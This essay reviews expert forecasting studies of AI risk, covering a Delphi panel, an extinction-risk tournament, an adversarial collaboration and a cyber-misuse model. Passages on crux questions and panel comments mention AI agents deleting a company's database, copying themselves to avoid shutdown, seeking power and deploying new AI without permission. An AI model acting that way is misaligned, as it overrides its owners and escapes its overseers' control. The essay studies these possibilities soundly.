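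Some disagreements that look theoretical may come from private information. The companies that develop AI hold the best evidence of how much it is speeding up AI research, such as the share of experiments that AI agents run. Gordon and Helmer had a similar problem with their panel on weapons, where secrecy restrained the people who knew about current projects and left the others uninformed. Anonymity doesn't solve this, because an employee who knows that an internal system has doubled the pace of research can give an early date but may not be free to explain it. The other panellists would see an unusually early forecast without a good reason for it, and might sensibly ignore it.

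## A three-round Delphi study of AI risks with 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a three-round Delphi study to ask 272 experts from 37 countries which AI risks were most severe, who was most vulnerable to them and who was responsible for addressing them. The researchers hoped the rounds would reveal genuine disagreements and remove artificial ones, such as those caused by misunderstanding a definition.

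### How the study worked

To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited 826 people, some nominated by colleagues, and 163 completed the survey. The other panellists came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form.

The 24 risks came from the AI Risk Repository, a database in which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) sorted risks from earlier publications into seven domains, such as misinformation and misuse by malicious actors. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, except in one question about their overall concerns. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, and the average expert rated about eight risks.

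For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" future and once for a future in which governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. They also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable 14 economic sectors and seven kinds of actor, such as AI users and AI developers, were to the risk, and how responsible each kind of actor was. An expert who answered every question for eight risks gave 224 of these five-point ratings.

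The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, experts saw histograms of the panel's answers, the panel's anonymized written reasons, and summaries of those reasons. An AI system wrote at least some of the summaries. The published example of feedback on severity comes from the third round only, so experts may have had just one chance to revise their severity estimates after seeing the panel's. To save time, the later questionnaires were pre-filled with each expert's previous answers. 214 experts (79%) completed all three rounds.

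### The headline estimates

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's public summary, reports that under business as usual, the panel's mean probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, the probability stayed above 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24.

The five risks with the highest expected severity were:

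| Risk | Expected severity (1–5) | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

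MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* defines expected severity as the average of the five severity levels, weighted by the probability of each. These five risks differ by only 0.05 of a point, so their order means little.

"Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy or privacy. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. Another thought cyberattacks involving AI already did enough damage each year to qualify. The scale also had no level for financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

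It was also unclear what to compare the harm with. An expert on unequal performance across groups asked whether to estimate all the harm from a biased medical formula, or only the harm beyond what doctors would have caused without it. In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a post announcing the results, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk and not just AI. He suggested that if they wouldn't change much, AI might have become associated with risks that it hadn't increased.

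Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line. They also didn't ask the experts how likely it was that at least one of the catastrophes would happen, and readers can't calculate this from the separate figures because the catastrophes are probably correlated.

### Agreement at the ends of the scale

The panel broadly agreed that AI users and the public were the most vulnerable. It assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", such as governments, regulators and standards bodies.

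In their methods section, Saeri and colleagues defined consensus for both kinds of rating as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it. In the supplement, they required only more than 50% on the median, and their chart captions mentioned only the 90% requirement. If 55% of experts choose 5, 37% choose 4 and 8% choose 3, the panel has reached consensus under the two looser definitions but not under the one in the methods section.

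The researchers found consensus on 81% of the actor-risk combinations with a median rating of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but on only 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). They conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable and diverge on the middle of the scale. They don't state which version of the consensus rule produced these percentages.

The rating scale could produce much of this difference by itself. Suppose experts' underlying opinions are always normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and each expert chooses the nearest available rating. Anyone whose opinion lies beyond the end of the scale has to choose the last rating.

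| Opinions centre on | Choose that rating | Choose a rating within one point | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 93% | Only under the captions' rule |
| 3 | 38% | 87% | Under no version |
| 5 | 69% | 93% | Under all three versions |

The experts in the bottom row disagree as much as those in the middle row, but the scale stops at 5, so they can't show it by answering 6 or 7. A median of 5 also means at least half of the answers are 5, so the supplement's requirement that more than 50% of answers fall on the median adds almost nothing there. The experts may really have agreed more about the most vulnerable groups, but the contrast between 81% and 14% is weak evidence of it.

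### How far apart the experts were on catastrophe

The researchers didn't apply a consensus criterion to severity because they considered the usual thresholds unsuitable for the answers they had collected. They had asked each expert for a whole distribution, since a single rating would hide the expert's own uncertainty. That was sensible, but they could still have reported, for example, the interquartile range of the probabilities that experts gave to a catastrophe. Instead they report means and remark that experts "diverge sharply" on how likely the worst outcomes are.

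We can estimate how sharply from the confidence intervals. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% interval around the mean of 21.5% runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, and 120 experts said they knew about this risk. The standard deviation of their answers was therefore roughly

√120 × (26.4 − 16.9) / 3.92 ≈ 27 percentage points

The standard deviation would be somewhat smaller if some of the 120 experts didn't answer. Since nobody can give a probability below zero, a standard deviation larger than the mean implies that many experts were well below 21.5% and some were far above it. For example, if three-quarters had said 6% and a quarter had said 68%, the mean would be 21.5% and the standard deviation would be about the same. The real answers were probably less neatly divided, but 21.5% is clearly a poor description of what a typical panellist believed.

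Some of the experts' reasons for these estimates came from different theories of AI. On the risk of AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's, one expert extrapolated from past trends that by 2030 AI could reliably complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, which would be enough for a sustained cyberattack on infrastructure. Another expected many narrow systems with smaller failures, and so gave extreme outcomes a lower probability. Others doubted that AI could have goals of its own.

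One panellist replied to this last argument, as given in the AI-written summary, with the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while trying to finish a job. Whatever is going on inside it, the agent is pursuing an aim that conflicts with its owner's. A sceptic could accept that this had happened and call it an ordinary software fault, much as Ben could accept the laboratory trials without changing his forecast.

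The experts agreed more about the effect of mitigations. Expected severity fell for all 24 risks, and the statistical tests suggest that most experts lowered their estimates. This gives experts with very different starting figures some common ground, though it would be odd to answer that sensible precautions make things worse. The experts may also have imagined different precautions, because the researchers described them only briefly. One panellist noticed lowering an estimate by about five percentage points and wondered how much of the change came from a habit of using round numbers.

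The panel's top concerns were scattered too. Everyone could choose up to three of the 24 risks, and the most common choice, cyberattacks and weapons, was on 26.8% of the lists. Concentration of power was on 23.5%, and large-scale disinformation and surveillance on 22.1%. If everyone had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have been on 12.5% of the lists on average. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but 20th in expected severity. That difference is hard to interpret because everyone answered the question about concerns, but only people who knew about a risk rated its severity.

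### AI welfare

The researchers left one risk, "AI welfare and rights", out of most of their charts because the experts had interpreted the questions about it differently. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, none of them to AI systems. The researchers instructed the experts to use the column on human and civil rights for this risk and adjust it for AI "where appropriate".

Some experts considered whether AI systems could suffer. One thought this almost certainly impossible with the systems we'd develop, but said that the suffering, if it did happen, could be many orders of magnitude worse than that of all factory farming. Another worried mainly about people making harmful decisions because they wrongly believed that AI could suffer. When asked who was responsible, some experts answered about harm to AI and others about harm to humans.

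Two experts could therefore have given the same rating to different risks, or different ratings while agreeing about both. The researchers warn against taking the low ratings as a judgement that the subject is unimportant. A further round could have removed the ambiguity by asking about the two harms separately, but the dispute about whether an AI system can suffer would have remained unresolved.

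### Whether answers moved between rounds

Saeri and colleagues don't report how much the answers changed between rounds in the paper or its supplement. MIT FutureTech labels its online severity chart "Round 3 Data". The study's data are public, so readers could calculate the changes if the files include all three rounds. The published results alone don't show whether the panel converged, so they can't show whether feedback contributed to the final agreement.

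The comments do show that some experts changed their minds. One changed education's rating from minimally to highly vulnerable to the risks of interacting AI agents after reading colleagues' comments. The expert explained that tutoring and grading systems could leak students' records or repeat one another's errors. This looks like learning from an argument, since the expert described how the harm could occur.

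Other experts did not move toward the group's ratings. One, who considered every kind of actor highly vulnerable to false information, wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating." Another moved away from the group, raising several ratings for overreliance because they thought the rest of the panel had rated them too low.

We can't tell how common any of these responses was. The researchers chose three to five comments for each risk, looking for ones that were clear, concrete, distinct and representative of several experts' reasoning, not for a sample of the experts who had changed their answers.

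### Facts, values or wording

Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreements about vulnerability as largely empirical, because better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to which risks. They describe disagreements about responsibility as largely normative. For instance, whether to blame a cloud provider when AI agents cause harm together depends on how much weight to give distant causes. The researchers conclude that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements.

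Some of the comments fit this account. One expert thought the panel had underrated the property sector's vulnerability to false information, because the sector handles a lot of money and already suffers from fraud. Researchers could check that against fraud figures. Employment figures couldn't refute another expert's argument that chatbot makers have no duty to look after call-centre workers who lose their jobs, just as solar panel makers have no duty to look after coal miners.

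Several of the disputes about vulnerability were about what the word meant. The study defined it as a combination of exposure to a risk and sensitivity to the harm. One expert agreed that attacks on AI systems would hurt users, but argued that only developers and deployers (the organisations that put AI into products and services) were exposed to the attacks. Another thought governance actors couldn't be vulnerable to a failure of governance, because they would be the ones failing and wouldn't be hurt. A clearer question might settle these two disagreements in a way that better evidence wouldn't.

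The disputes about responsibility were partly factual. The researchers had defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, and only obligation is plainly a matter of values. Two experts, for example, made claims that someone could investigate. One believed the panel had overestimated the technical ability of general-purpose developers to keep AI from polluting the supply of information, and wanted deployers to take more responsibility. The other blamed infrastructure providers for biased AI because they decide which models and bias checks to offer, and at what price.

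Other differences in the responsibility ratings may not have reflected real disagreement. One expert rated governance actors as minimally responsible for fraud, reasoning that judges aren't responsible for crimes and that regulators are responsible for making other people deal with the problem. An expert who rated governance actors as highly responsible because they must pass and enforce regulations might have fully agreed with that reasoning.

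Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask separately who could act, who should act and whose action would make the difference. Separate ratings would have shown whether experts disagreed about facts or duties, but would have lengthened an already very long questionnaire. Without those ratings, it is too simple to treat disputes about vulnerability as empirical and disputes about responsibility as normative.

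The claim that Delphi exposes disagreements is well supported, mostly by the experts' written reasons. Showing that it doesn't resolve them would require the missing figures on how ratings changed between rounds. In the published comments on ratings, which all come from the second and third rounds, experts were still arguing over definitions. So the study hadn't removed all the artificial disagreement it was meant to remove, and better wording might have resolved some of what remained.

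### Self-selection and pre-filled answers

The makeup of the panel may explain some of the agreement. The researchers note that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be unusually worried about them, and that experts may worry most about the risks they specialise in. Specialists in AI risk may also share assumptions about who can prevent harm. Only nine panellists said they worked for a leading AI company, about 4% of those who named a type of employer. A panel with more developers might have agreed less on giving developers primary responsibility.

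Self-selection doesn't easily explain the wide disagreement about catastrophe, because we'd expect volunteers with a common interest in AI risk to resemble one another more than AI experts in general do. The range of opinion in the wider field may be even greater. Self-selection does make comparisons between risks less reliable, because a different group of experts rated each one. The 34 people who rated environmental harm may have been more alarmed about their subject than the 163 who rated lack of transparency were about theirs.

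Dropout could also have affected the result. Fifty-eight experts on the original panel didn't complete all three rounds, and the researchers don't report whether those experts' first answers differed from everyone else's.

The pre-filled questionnaires could also have preserved disagreement. An expert with more than 200 ratings to review could easily leave most of them unchanged, and the result would look the same as if the expert had considered the panel's arguments and rejected them. Pre-filling helps prevent accidental changes, since people who answer from scratch may change a 4 to a 3 because they've forgotten their earlier rating. But it also makes an unchanged rating weak evidence of a firm opinion.

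The researchers could have tested this by giving a random half of the panel blank questionnaires in the third round, with the same feedback as the other half. If the answers from the experts with blank questionnaires had ended up closer together, part of the disagreement in the published results would have come from people leaving pre-filled answers unchanged.

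## What happened when people who disagreed about AI risk tried to persuade each other

The study of 272 experts did not establish whether reading one another's reasons had changed anyone's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the LEAP surveys, measured this in two projects where people with very different views of AI risk tried to persuade each other. Neither was a standard Delphi study, but the participants had more time to argue than a Delphi panel normally does, and in the first project they could earn money by being persuasive. If exchanging reasons leads experts on this subject to agree, these projects should have shown it.

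### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, known for their accurate short-range forecasts. Everyone estimated the chance that various dangers would cause human extinction, or a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population within five years. They also answered some of 45 shorter-range questions. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with one of the organisers, set out four stages:

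1. Participants made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of people like themselves, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers combined the teams, so that experts and superforecasters worked together and revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and made its last revisions.

The participants explained their forecasts at every stage, and wrote more than five million words.

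The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay participants for accurate forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that slow feedback makes ordinary forecasting tournaments a poor fit for such long-range questions. So the organisers also paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. The participants best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. People with typical opinions may find it easier to guess what everyone else thinks, so this result doesn't show that the lower estimates were right.

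| Forecast | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Asteroids and other natural causes lead to extinction by 2100 | 0.004% | Almost the same |
| World output grows by more than 15% in some year before 2100 | 25% | 2–3% |
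| Advanced AI exists | 2046 | 2060 |
| AI has written three bestsellers | 2038 | 2050 |

The two groups agreed about asteroids, for which there are records going back millions of years. They were also fairly close on when AI would acquire particular abilities. They disagreed much more about how those abilities would affect the economy and people, so a panel that forecast only capabilities would have looked almost united.

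According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds over four months of discussion, even among the most active participants. We don't know whether the shorter-range forecasts converged, because too few people gave both an early and a late answer to the same question.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Some possible explanations involve the format. In the comments on the announcement, one reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters therefore had fewer experts to learn from, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to their views. A participant agreed that dropout had contributed but thought other causes mattered more, and suspected that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. The second stage may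 have encouraged this, because people spent it with their own side before meeting the other.

Another participant usually waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the details. This person also found it hard to feel any connection to teammates, who were about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Anonymity is meant to help a Delphi panel by removing social pressure, but here it may also have given people less reason to take part. A participant quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* complained that few of the experts seemed to know much about machine learning, and that the persuasion was spread too thinly across 59 questions.

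Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest another explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, which is that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when nobody could soon prove their forecasts wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

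The first of these findings fits a difference in theory just as well. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses people would make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and extreme ones for 2100. The second finding is harder to explain by a difference in theory, but people often assume that others share their opinions, whether or not they have a motive to.

Part of the gap had little to do with AI. People who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, perhaps because they thought the world was more fragile. The two sides may also have used small numbers differently. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, such as "1 in 1,000" instead of "0.1%", their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's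 participants, but the institute hadn't tested this.

### The first forecasts to come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability that each group had given to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
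| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad result in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together makes the actual results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence in the experts' favour if the four questions were independent, but a single surprise, the speed at which language models improved, probably affected all of them.

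The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also less accurate on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture.

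Over all 38 questions, experts answering in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Assuming that the world mostly stays as it is therefore worked well on average, although it worked badly for the questions about AI.

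People who had made more accurate short-range forecasts were neither more nor less worried about the long-term risks, so we can't yet settle the dispute by trusting whoever has the better record. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists by then. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

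### Eight weeks in opposing pairs

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worrying about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds.

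The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly through the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways of doing good, and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The institute expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

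Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, in this case questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might change their forecasts for 2100. Participants also argued on an online forum, and most of the sceptics questioned AI risk specialists in three seminars. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

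The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about a fifth, but persuasion seems to have had little to do with it, though a Delphi organiser might well have reported it as convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, about as many people lowered their forecasts as raised them, and their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

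Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock either. At the end, everyone listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists mostly matched. The concerned group knew, for instance, that the sceptics thought it would be extremely hard to kill everybody. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' list left out an important argument the concerned group had made, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Some participants also thought the other side had misunderstood them. More time might have helped, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that even 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

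### How to score a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four. For every question, they estimated the probability that the answer would be "yes" and their forecast of existential catastrophe if it was. The researchers calculated the forecast for a "no" from these figures.

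A question is a good crux for someone if the answer is uncertain and would change their forecast a lot. If p is the person's current forecast and q is the forecast they would give after learning the answer, the size of the change is

D(q, p) = q log₁₀(q/p) + (1 − q) log₁₀((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average size of the change over the two possible answers:

value = P(yes) × D(q if yes, p) + P(no) × D(q if no, p)

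Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. They would raise their estimate to 28% if it does and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. The question scores 0.0045. That is about 2% of the score for a question that would reveal whether the catastrophe was going to happen, but it was still one of the better scores in the project. Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms in the score because they thought a change in risk from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

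No single question was likely to change the sceptics' forecasts much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. Otherwise the average of their possible future forecasts would be higher than their present one.

#### Why one of the best cruxes closes only 5% of the gap

A second score measures how much closer together two people should expect to be once they know the answer. One of the best questions by this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the wild. The typical result came from a sceptic and a concerned participant whom the researchers call Blake and Yael:

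| | Current forecast | Chance of a yes | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

A yes would widen the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 30.3, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A no would narrow it to 19.2. The researchers combined the two estimates of the probability of a yes using the geometric mean of odds, which gave about 22%. Weighting the two gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48 points because they calculated a 5.35% reduction with their logarithmic measure and then applied it to the original gap of 22.7 points.

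The reduction is small for a reason that applies to any crux. If Yael's own probability of a yes is right, her forecast will on average stay at 22.9% after she learns the answer. The calculation moves her towards Blake only because it uses a combined probability of a yes that is about 9 percentage points lower than hers. Her forecasts after a yes and after a no differ by 11 points, so she moves by about one point on average (9% of 11). A question could close most of the gap only if the two confidently predicted different answers and the answer would greatly change at least one of their forecasts.

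The 5% applies to one question, not to everything people will learn by 2030. The researchers didn't ask what would happen if several surprising things occurred together. The forecasts were also unstable. The concerned participants estimated the chance of existential catastrophe if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Their median forecast was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. Individual answers to the hour-long version ranged from 6% to 90%.

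### Which cruxes recent events bear on

These are the median forecasts for some of the questions that later events have made more interesting:

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned, sceptics) | Concerned group's forecast if yes, if no | Sceptics' forecast if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 23.8% | 0.12%, 0.10% |
| AI passes a test of coding ability | 65%, 70% | 25%, 16% | 0.12%, 0.12% |
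| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.1% |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30%, 5% | 30%, 17.8% | 0.20%, 0.12% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software, unasked and without permission | 10%, 2% | 30%, 20.7% | 0.21%, 0.10% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% |

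AI has made the most obvious progress in mathematics. It reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. In 2023 the sceptics thought this kind of progress more likely than the concerned group did, and neither group expected it to change their forecasts much. The same is largely true of coding, where METR has measured rapid progress that both groups already expected. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that impressive new abilities will convert the sceptics.

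Incidents in which AI agents get around their restrictions bear on the third and fourth questions, but a single incident may not settle either. The answer to the third is yes only if an evaluator concludes that AI has all three abilities. The answer to the fourth is yes only if the system cost at least $10 million to develop and its developers try to disable or destroy it. If they corrected its behaviour and kept using it, the answer could still be no. The fifth question is similarly strict. The AI Futures Project's estimate that AI is speeding up research at one company is relevant, but employees there may have asked for all of that work.

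The last question was the most informative for the sceptics. The tournament's superforecasters would have to raise their median from 0.38% to at least 5%, a thirteenfold increase. LEAP's superforecasters have recently raised their estimates of how much AI will change society by 2040, but a forecaster can expect AI to matter as much as electricity without expecting it to kill everyone.

### Agreement over a thousand years

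The two groups disagreed less when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI or its misuse, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
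| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

In the last row, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. (The sceptics' first three figures add up to about 40% because each is a separate median.) Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group).

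Two changes to the question produced this agreement. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. Adding the milder outcomes cut the ratio to about five, although the gap grew from 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the period to a thousand years then cut the ratio to 1.3 and the gap to ten points. Some of the sceptics' concern was about people misusing AI in ways that make life much worse, which they thought slightly more likely than the concerned group did.

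Much of the dispute is about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected some important tasks to need people for a long time, robots to lag behind software, and governments or high costs to keep powerful AI from spreading. But it's hard to know how much the agreement about the year 3023 means. A sceptic who answers 30% may have a specific danger in mind, or may just feel unable to rule anything out over such a long period.

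### Whether different theories explain the deadlock

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the groups trusted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and wanted evidence of AI doing something dangerous. The concerned group doubted that history was much of a guide to something so new, and pointed out that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

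One concerned participant, whom the researchers call Teshi, thought the two sides started from opposite defaults. If humanity dies out only when five things all go wrong, and each has a 50% chance of going wrong, the risk is about 3%. If humanity survives only when five things all go right, and each has a 50% chance of going right, the risk is about 97%. Both calculations have five steps, so a general distrust of long arguments can't explain why someone would prefer the first. That person must already think humanity survives by default.

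The participants also interpreted the same event in opposite ways. The researchers asked what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten participants thought this would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was on its way. This is good evidence that theories affected the forecasts, but the theories didn't divide neatly between the two camps, since the concerned group split six to five.

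A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary doubted that the groups had different worldviews. If the concerned participants trust long arguments only when the subject is AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another commenter replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the other side. The researchers could test whether the groups' worldviews differ by asking both about several unrelated disputes and seeing whether the same people trusted theoretical arguments each time.

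The deadlock is less surprising given that the institute chose people because they disagreed, and left out anyone with a forecast in the middle, who might have been easier to persuade. With 11 people on each side, the study was also too small to show how firmly AI experts in general hold their views.

Social ties may matter too. Many of the concerned participants came from one network. In the earlier tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meeting. Both groups in the collaboration cared most about what their own side would think in 2030. The concerned group's median forecast would fall to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question wouldn't change their forecasts at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think people were mostly treating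 their peers' opinions as a sign that new evidence had appeared, rather than planning to conform, but they acknowledge that they can't separate the two.

Both sides may have been prone to motivated reasoning. People who have built careers around AI safety might not want to find that the danger is small, and superforecasters might not want to abandon the habits that made them successful. But opponents seldom convert each other even when they can run experiments together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. The scholars rarely gave up their original theories, although many came to understand the problem better. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". These scholars had all finished or nearly finished their projects,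 so they may have got on better than most opponents would.

People often learn their theories from their colleagues, so theory and social ties aren't really competing explanations. Differences in theory best explain what the two sides said, including why the sceptics wanted demonstrations and why the concerned group cared so much about progress in alignment, the attempt to make AI pursue the goals people intend. They don't explain why each person found one theory more convincing than the other.

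The forecasts can help detect some of the motivated reasoning. If METR or a similar group hasn't found the three dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, the concerned participants should become a little less worried. If it has, the median sceptic should raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%. Participants who don't change their forecasts would have to explain what else they had learned, or admit that the question had never been a crux for them.

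## Estimating AI misuse risk with small panels and simulated experts

The sceptics and the concerned participants argued about everything AI might do by 2100. A panel can also estimate something much narrower, such as how much more damage ransomware gangs would do each year if they had an AI that could solve certain hacking problems. (Ransomware locks a company's files until it pays.) In 2025, the research group SaferAI asked nine cybersecurity experts this question. It also used a language model to simulate the experts, which is far cheaper but may not produce any real disagreement.

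### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI used a modified form of Delphi called the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. As Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the experts first make estimates alone, then discuss one another's figures and reasons as a group. They revise their estimates alone, and the organisers combine the revised figures. The group discussion gives up some of Delphi's anonymity, and the experts don't have to agree at the end.

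For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. For example, an expert might put an attack's chance of success between 40% and 80%, with a best guess of 65%, and be 70% confident in that range. Experts give the limits before their confidence because this order is supposed to reduce overconfidence.

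The ranges also help organisers interpret disagreement. If one expert says 30% and another says 60%, but both give ranges from 10% to 80%, they may just be unsure. If their ranges are narrow and don't overlap, they probably have different information or theories, and the organisers should find out which.

### Where nine experts disagreed

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked the experts about gangs of roughly ten people who attack small companies through flaws in their websites. The researchers calculated the yearly damage as

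damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

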